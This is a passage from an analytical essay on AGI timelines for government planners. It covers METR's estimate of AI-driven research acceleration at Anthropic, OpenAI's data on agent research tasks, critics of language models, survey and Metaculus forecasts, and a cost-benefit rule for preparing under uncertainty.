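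METR found a much smaller benefit when it tested agents on a real project. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per run to improve on this. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, though it considered this figure very uncertain. Newer models might do better, but the result shows that agents may add little once experts have found most of the easy improvements.

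Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any such chart can show whether AI is improving exponentially. A degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on a thermometer, but AI capability has no such unit. Going from one hour to two may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from one week to two. This is a good reason to distrust claims about how fast "intelligence" is growing, but it matters less to a planner who wants to know whether AI can do a particular job.

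### Progress inside Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, the trend could become steeper. METR looked for evidence of this at Anthropic in a study published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the study between August 12 and October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

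METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

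The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The gap may exist because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

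OpenAI's own figures show a smaller change. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI has progressed by 16.4 index points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, though OpenAI used an internal version of the index.

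METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration in October 2026, perhaps 80% of it. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think greater spending and other inputs explain much of it. Both views could be partly right, because a company can spend more on staff and experiments as well as on training compute.

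In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who use the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If this were accurate, most of the extra work would not be producing better models, since progress has only doubled. Researchers may be waiting for experiments to finish, or they may misjudge how long the work would have taken without AI.

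METR saw no evidence that a lack of ideas, data or computing power would prevent further progress during the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because it had changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times as it received more information. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings at length in his newsletter, thezvi, and treats them as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. His conclusion extends a trend that began about a year ago at one company.

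Outsiders can't check much of the study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the redacted material includes most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the question that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

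Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and noted its finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR had learned that most of the benefit came from AI that assisted people, but it saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

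The study also shows how hard it is to act on a signpost, since well-informed people can disagree about whether it has been reached even when it was chosen in advance. Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring once AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, it reported that its models had not reached this point. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also found that the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

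### How agents do on real research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimated that in October agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%, so agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

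Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 35% at launching training runs, 29% at building the environments models train in, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

These agents still need people. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that an agent's seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI's researchers said that most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra came from people, although one said an agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than AI at recognising promising ideas but was not at all sure this would last.

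They nevertheless value the agents highly. By October the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent use a day at list prices. When OpenAI asked 101 employees what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also classed GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it had released at its "High" level for AI self-improvement.

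In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses this kind of data to argue that the famous charts are misleading. He says agents at Google succeed 80% of the time only on real tasks that take a person about nine minutes or less. For OpenAI the figure is about 16 minutes, after he adjusts for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores give horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

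METR had expected some gap because its human times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster. This could account for much of the gap but not all of it. Real assignments are also messier than benchmark tasks, and METR's results on judgement support that explanation.

A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the trend by about 18 months, the time five doublings take at METR's rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. Naam's evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charted trend.

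A rough calculation shows why people can look at the same company and disagree. If success at OpenAI follows METR's type of curve, and typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 54 minutes in March to about 2 hours 20 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to about 17. The 80% result is uncertain because it extends the curve to much shorter tasks than the figures cover. But together the results suggest that agents have become much better at hard assignments without becoming much more dependable on easy ones.

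OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. The figures understate progress if researchers now delegate harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. Naam's data still deserve more weight than a benchmark for judging whether AI can replace researchers, because the data describe work that researchers needed done.

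### Whether language models are the wrong route

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, does not think large language models can reach human-level intelligence. In his view, systems that learn mainly by predicting text do not model the physical world well enough to reason and plan as people do. He wants to build systems that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data. If he is right, horizons on software tasks could keep growing for years without bringing AGI much closer.

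LeCun has underestimated language models before. In a 2022 interview, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a far more powerful language model would never learn this. Within about a year, chatbots were answering the question correctly. This doesn't refute his wider argument, since describing how objects move is much easier than controlling a robot that has to move them.

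Other limits have fallen in the same way. Karnofsky (2025) observed in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that until about a decade earlier, anyone could name simple things AI did badly, such as identifying objects in pictures or transcribing speech. AI had since matched people on the standard tests of these abilities, and it was catching up on new tests more and more quickly. He concluded that AI no longer had stable, well-understood limits that policymakers could rely on.

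The ARC-AGI tests are a good example because their designers wanted to measure what language models lacked. The first version, which the computer scientist François Chollet introduced in 2019, consists of small visual puzzles that most people can solve without special knowledge. Early language models solved almost none of them, but by 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98%.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments and makes it work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released this version in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

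On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% using software that helped it manage its memory during the test. OpenAI had designed those memory features. The Foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare GPT-6 Astra with other models, and does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

The difference between those two scores supports part of Marcus's case. He has long argued that language models need symbolic tools, meaning conventional software that follows explicit rules. He credits much of the progress in early 2026 to code interpreters, programs that verify answers, and the software around the models. He therefore thinks the progress vindicates his approach and does not show that making language models larger will lead to AGI.

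Marcus may be right about the cause, but this gives planners little reassurance. AI companies already combine language models with such tools and can add whatever else works. A finance ministry needs to know whether AI will be able to do people's jobs, and it matters little whether that AI is a pure language model. His argument would matter more if progress required an invention nobody has made, because then a larger budget and better software would not be enough.

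### Whether the expectation of AGI has any basis

Six researchers, including the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi and the computer scientist Julian Togelius, make that stronger argument in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi et al., 2026). They call the expectation that companies will soon achieve AGI "baseless". Their paper replies to one in which Alan Chan and others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, predict that AI research will soon be fully automated.

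Hattiangadi and colleagues point out that Chan's team does not specify exactly what progress would lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Better AI depends on model design, chips, data and training environments, and progress could stall in any of these. Better AI might also depend on discoveries in cognitive science that nobody has made. They argue that nobody knows how to build AGI, or they would have built it already. If people don't know how to make machines more intelligent than themselves, there is little reason to think machines will work it out, because being able to write and debug code is far from enough.

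They are right that nobody has a detailed plan and that automating programming is not the same as automating discovery. OpenAI's finding that most key ideas still come from people supports them, as do the useless test designs in METR's November update. Their article appeared on November 4, the day before METR's study of Anthropic. METR had looked for the kinds of bottleneck they describe and found none that would stop progress within a year, but METR was unsure, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

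Their argument is weaker where it goes from calling the claim that AGI is close "highly uncertain" to concluding that any rational estimate of the chance of an AGI catastrophe should be tiny. If nobody knows what AGI requires, it may not require a distant breakthrough. Engineers have also repeatedly improved language models through experiment without first having a theory of intelligence. The researchers who built GPT-4 could not have given a precise plan for a system that would solve 98% of Chollet's puzzles.

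A planner persuaded by all of the critics' evidence could reasonably expect AGI later than the AI companies do. Leaving AGI out of a ten-year plan, however, would require positive evidence that some obstacle will last ten years. Weak judgement and poor reliability seem the most likely to last that long at present, but the November 2026 results measure how large these problems are now, not how long they will take to solve.

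## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive and how they have fared

Several groups have estimated how long it will take to solve the remaining problems. Their central dates for AGI, or something close to it, mostly fall between 2027 and 2050. The dates differ partly because the groups define AGI differently and attach different conditions to their forecasts, and partly because they disagree about how fast AI is improving. Most forecasters have recently underestimated progress on AI tests, but people have expected human-level AI too early since the 1960s.

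### Why a planner needs more than the median

The median of an AGI forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. Two forecasters with the same median can give very different probabilities that AGI will arrive in the next ten years.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone's median is 20 years from now. One common way to describe an uncertain wait is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The chance that AGI arrives within t years is then:

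P(t) = Φ(ln(t/m) / s)

Here m is the median number of years until AGI, and s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the number of years, which measures how unsure the forecaster is. Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. When m is 20 and s is 1, the chance of AGI is Φ(−1.39), or about 8%, within five years and Φ(−0.69), or about 24%, within ten.

| Log standard deviation | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years |
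|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| 1 | 8% | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 32% | 50% | 68% |

All three forecasters would give the same short answer, "20 years". But a finance ministry that prepares for anything with at least a 10% chance of happening within ten years would ignore AGI on the forecast in the top row and prepare for it on the other two.

The single most likely year also differs from the median. When s is 1, it is about seven years away, because the remaining probability is spread over many later decades. Someone who sets a scenario in that year will therefore still think AGI will probably arrive later.

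Medians also move as time passes. If five years go by without AGI and the forecaster in the middle row learns nothing else, the median should move from year 20 to about year 22, because arrival in the first five years has been ruled out. A median that moves a little later therefore doesn't prove that the original forecast was wrong.

### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The institute also surveys superforecasters, who have predicted political events unusually well.

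AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from its users. The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the group's forecasts on November 10.

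| Forecast | Date of answers | Respondents | What has to arrive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Expert panel | Commercial AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 50% by 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
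| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,900 users | One system that passes a long Turing test and exams in many subjects, and can assemble a model car | 50% by October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | The group's own forecasters | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development |

The median expert on the institute's panel thought it 80% likely that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters had a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

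Multiplying the experts' figures by 0.8 removes the condition and gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median around 2057. A lognormal curve through the 2039 and 2050 figures implies a chance of about 13% by 2036, the last year of the hypothetical ministry's plan. These estimates are rough, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

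The experts also differ a great deal from one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a planner can see from the panel's median alone.

The median forecast in the AI Impacts surveys moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Only about 10% of the people invited to the latest survey responded. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it sampled from. The answers also predate any developments in 2025 and 2026.

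Metaculus users forecast earlier dates. In early 2026 they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). By July their median forecast had moved to October 2032.

### The November revision

Eli Lifland and colleagues mainly forecast a narrower milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All of the group's forecasters now expect it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

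They extrapolated the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose good experiments, and got July or September 2027. Other simple extrapolations gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. They also ran their existing model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic. The median date in those runs was February 2027.

Most of the methods start from the METR study or from Anthropic's own data, so their results are less independent than they look. If METR overestimated the acceleration, which outsiders can't easily check, most of the dates are too early.

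Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November at less than 4%. The group responded by looking for flaws in its model. A result this unexpected is also a reason to suspect the measurement, especially since METR itself would not have been surprised by a much smaller figure. The authors said they had published quickly because the subject was urgent, and that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

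Zvi Mowshowitz, who broadly agrees with them, was more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

### How much definitions and conditions explain

Forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2042. It also asked when people could automate every occupation, and the median was 2098. The two questions sound almost the same, since an occupation consists of tasks, but the answers were 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, though different definitions and phrasing may explain part of it. Neither date should be taken as a precise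 statement of what researchers believe.

Metaculus has a separate question about "weakly general" AI, which has to pass easier tests. In July the median forecast was August 2028, about four years earlier than for the stricter question.

Different definitions do not explain why the AI Futures Project expects AGI so much earlier than the institute's panel. The project's milestone is at least as demanding, because the AI has to beat the top experts, not just a professional at the 90th percentile. The panel's definition does limit the cost and require most panelists to agree that AGI exists, and they might take a few years to agree after it arrives. But these requirements could hardly account for a difference of two decades.

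The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody slows development, and that condition matters more. If, for illustration, there were a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay AGI beyond 2027, the group's range of 35–65% would fall to about 25–45%. A government should use the lower range to plan for what will happen and the higher one to decide whether a slowdown is needed.

Even the lower range is far above the 13% that the panel's answers imply for 2036, which is nine years later. Most of this gap is therefore a real disagreement about AI. The panel answered six months before METR's study appeared, and some members have probably moved their dates earlier since then, though they may not have moved them far. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, when AI improved quickly, experts who answered both times raised their expectation of AI's impact by 2040 by only 0.2 points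 on a ten-point scale.

### Whether most researchers doubt that AGI is near

*Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) argued that policymakers were acting on a belief that most experts did not share. Its main evidence was a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, in which 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

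The survey question was about a method, not a date. A researcher can believe that larger versions of the 2025 models would never become AGI and also that somebody will find the missing idea by 2030. Salvaggio's title follows from the survey only if companies will just scale up what they already have, or if new ideas will take a long time to find. In 2025 companies were already doing more than scaling, by training models to reason step by step and giving them tools, and it isn't clear whether respondents counted these as current approaches.

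In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. In the same poll, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, a total of 66%. Since 52.4% and 66% add up to 118.4%, at least 18% of respondents must have believed both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it already existed or would within five years.

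The poll is too small to show what researchers in general believe. Its definition of AGI was also fairly easy to meet, requiring only that a system match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. But it shows that researchers' doubts about current methods are a poor guide to when they expect AGI.

Salvaggio's title was probably still right in March 2025. Researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey three months earlier gave a median date of 2042, and few people would call 17 years imminent. But that median also implies an even chance that AGI will arrive while many existing pension rules and power stations are still in use.

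### Where forecasters underestimated progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted risks to humanity and some nearer-term events, described in its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025 (Williams 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*).

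This result alone would not discredit them, because about one in every 43 events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance will happen. But many later errors were in the same direction.

In December 2024, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. In 2025, however, the institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need years to fully validate the result.

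In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored many predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

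Todd judges that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when the executives said "six months", people should have assumed six to 18 months.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded within weeks that her forecast was too low. On January 14, 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out only two and a half months after the previous leader. By March 5, she had raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

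METR's November result for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, which is at the top of her January range but well below her March guess. The year was not yet over, and she had warned that METR might struggle to create tasks long enough to measure the best agents. Still, her January forecast may turn out to be more accurate than her March revision.

### Where forecasters expected too much

The most famous errors are much older. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 1967 fellow AI researcher Marvin Minsky wrote that within a generation researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence. Both had seen computers prove theorems and play board games, and they expected other abilities to follow quickly. But for decades, programs remained unable to recognise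 a cat or hold a conversation.

Some recent predictions have failed sooner. TechBullion reports that Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026.

*AI 2027* makes enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade its accuracy. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so a year of the scenario was taking about 18 months. They later raised their estimate to about 75%, and in August to between 70% and 90%.

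On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, the scenario had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, while the scenario had companies reaching that level in June. Its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The authors also judged most of their descriptions correct, including one of agents that look impressive in demonstrations but often bungle ordinary errands.

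The authors graded their own forecasts, but they found that progress had been slower than predicted, which is not the result they had most reason to want. They had expected progress to be somewhat slower than in the scenario, because it described the most likely course of events and not their median forecast. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario, although this relies on METR's estimate.

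The group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November revision moved the group's dates earlier again.

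In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus was that AGI was about 50 years away. By the end of 2024 the median had fallen to about 2031, but about a year later it was 2033. Part of that two-year delay is to be expected when a year passes without AGI. But AI was beating most benchmark forecasts during that period, so users evidently did not think that higher scores brought AGI closer at the same rate.

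### From benchmarks to AGI

A forecaster who was right about past benchmarks deserves more trust about the next one, but it is less clear how much more trust they deserve about AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, warns that people who are good at predicting current events may not be good at predicting radically new ones decades ahead. This caution applies both to superforecasters who expect AGI in 2047 and to people who have correctly predicted two years of progress in coding.

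The errors are also less independent than they look. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. That one mistake would have made a forecaster's numbers too low for mathematics, coding and time horizons. Many of the surprises were also in fields where a computer can check the answer.

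The same forecasters were more accurate about the economy. Todd and most others expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and he thinks they were right. An AGI forecast is about when AI will be able to do most or all cognitive work, so it depends at least partly on whatever has kept AI systems with high test scores from changing the economy more.

Even forecasters who expect AGI soon struggle to connect it with a test score. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) listed the weaknesses of using time horizons to predict when AI could replace a company's programmers. The forecasters did not know what horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. They preferred to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers' work, which is closer to the outcome they want to predict but harder to measure.

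The record is still a reason for planners to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the institute's panel does. If the experts are making the same kind of mistake about AGI that they made about benchmarks, and the true wait is, for illustration, half as long as they think, their conditional median would move from 2050 to 2038, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would rise from about 13% to about 34%. If the errors are limited to mathematics and coding, the chance would stay near 13%. The ministry would need a contingency plan in either case, but neither probability would justify making AGI its main case.

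Someone who trusts the AI Futures Project could reasonably go further, but its central dates moved several years in both directions within 20 months. A budget based on them would have needed rewriting each time.

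## The argument from unequal costs and long lead times

A 13% chance of AGI by 2036 is high enough to justify some preparations but far too low to justify others. AGI realists argue that being unprepared when AGI comes would usually be much worse than preparing for AGI that doesn't come. They add that some preparations take so many years that a government has to start them before it can tell whether AGI is coming.

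### A rule for when to prepare

A government that wants to keep its expected losses as low as possible should adopt a measure when:

p · r · L > C + (1 − p) · D

Here p is the chance that AGI arrives in the planning period, and L is the loss if it arrives and the country is unprepared. r is the share of that loss that the measure averts, minus any harm the measure does in that case. C is what the measure costs whether or not AGI arrives. D is the extra harm it does if AGI does not arrive, for example because rules written for AGI keep ordinary software off the market.

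Suppose, for illustration, that L is $1 trillion, r is 5%, C is $2 billion and D is $3 billion. In billions of dollars, the rule becomes 50p > 2 + 3(1 − p), or 53p > 5. The government should adopt the measure if it thinks the chance of AGI is above about 9.4%.

The threshold is low because one mistake is much more expensive than the other. A government that prepares unnecessarily loses $5 billion. A government that could have prepared but didn't loses $48 billion, which is the $50 billion in losses the measure would have averted minus the $2 billion it saved. The second mistake is almost ten times as expensive, so the government should risk the first even when AGI is unlikely.

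In general, the break-even chance is (C + D) / (rL + D). The table shows how it changes with r and D, the two least certain numbers, when L is $1 trillion and C is $2 billion.

| Share of loss averted (r) | D = 0 | D = $3 billion | D = $10 billion | D = $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 38% | 60% | 80% |
| 5% | 4% | 9.4% | 20% | 40% |
| 20% | 1% | 2.5% | 6% | 14% |

Nobody has tested a measure against AGI, so any value of r is a guess. D is hard to estimate because it includes products that nobody built. L is uncertain too, but it affects the result only through rL, so someone who expects half the loss can halve r instead.

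The two earlier estimates for AGI by 2036, 13% and 34%, lead to the same decision in nine of the table's 12 cells. A government might therefore learn more by examining whether the measure would work than by debating timelines.

### Measures that take years

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began more than five years later, in August 2026. To have those powers by then, the EU had to start 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

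Long preparation times matter because a measure helps only if it is ready before AGI arrives. Take the earlier forecast with a median of 20 years, which gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving within five years and a 24% chance within ten. If the measure in the example takes five years to prepare and a government starts now, it will be ready in time if AGI arrives between years five and ten, which has a 16% chance. The expected benefit is 16% of $50 billion, or $8 billion. The expected cost is $2 billion plus 76% of $3 billion, or about $4.3 billion, so the measure is still worthwhile.

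If the government waits five years for better evidence, the measure will be ready in year ten and will avert nothing in the period. If the measure takes only one year, the government could wait four years, look at the evidence again, and still be ready by year five.

The organiser of an outdoor concert on Saturday has the same problem if Thursday's forecast is bad. She can cancel now or wait for Friday's forecast. Waiting makes sense if forecasts usually become much more precise overnight and cancelling on Friday costs only a little more, but not if Friday's forecast will be just as vague or the caterers need two days' notice.

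### The aliens and the fire alarm

The lead-time argument predates today's chatbots. In May 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* in The Independent. They asked readers to imagine that a superior alien civilisation sent the message "We'll arrive in a few decades", and whether humanity would just reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". They thought this was more or less what was happening with AI. Apart from a few non-profit institutes, they wrote, hardly anyone was doing serious research on how to avoid the risks.

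The comparison makes the case look easier than it is, because the aliens have announced that they are coming and roughly when, whereas AGI might arrive in three years, in 50 or never. AI also has a long history of false predictions, and people would be slower to respond to an alien message if a hundred earlier ones had been false. But the op-ed is right that a distant date is a poor reason for doing nothing if the preparations take decades.

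*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) addresses people who would rather wait for a clear sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the non-profits named in the op-ed. He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill in questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

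Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone leave without looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire, since most alarms are false. He predicts that AGI will have no such alarm. There will be signs that it is coming, but people will always be able to dispute them, and they won't agree that it is time to act until somebody has an AGI running.

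Yudkowsky supports this with cases in which even the inventors were surprised. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that not knowing how to build something feels the same 50 years before the event as it does two years before, particularly to people outside the leading project. He does not claim that every prediction of 50 years means the event is two years away.

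These examples are hand-picked. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky were also insiders, and they made the opposite mistake of expecting human-level AI within a generation. Together, the cases suggest that expert intuition about timing is poor in both directions. This is enough for Yudkowsky's argument, but it gives no reason to think AGI is close.

He also describes a conference panel at which famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers, one of which was that a robot could not unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. Planners can still use the question, because anyone who is sure what AI will be unable to do in ten years should find it easy to name something it will be unable to do in two.

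Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that people need an alarm. A summary of her reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, lists risks that people took seriously without any single moment when worrying became acceptable, including the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and recombinant DNA. Concern can grow gradually as surveys and respected people make it easier to express. She also suggests people could try to build alarms for AGI.

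Events since 2017 support both of them. Senators, newspaper columnists and the heads of AI companies now say in public that AGI may be a few years away, so the embarrassment has faded without an alarm, as Grace would expect. But people still disagree about what the signs mean. For example, METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached a warning threshold it had set for itself.

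Yudkowsky's most practical demand is that anyone who plans to do nothing about the aliens yet be able to say which preparations people should start, and how many years before the landing. Anyone without such a schedule is probably just procrastinating. A finance ministry could reasonably postpone most of its preparations for AGI, but it should be able to produce a schedule for them.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

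Critics sometimes call this kind of reasoning Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring back an enormous reward tomorrow. You are almost certain that he is lying. But if you decide by multiplying each payoff by its probability, you will hand over the wallet as long as the promised reward is large enough.

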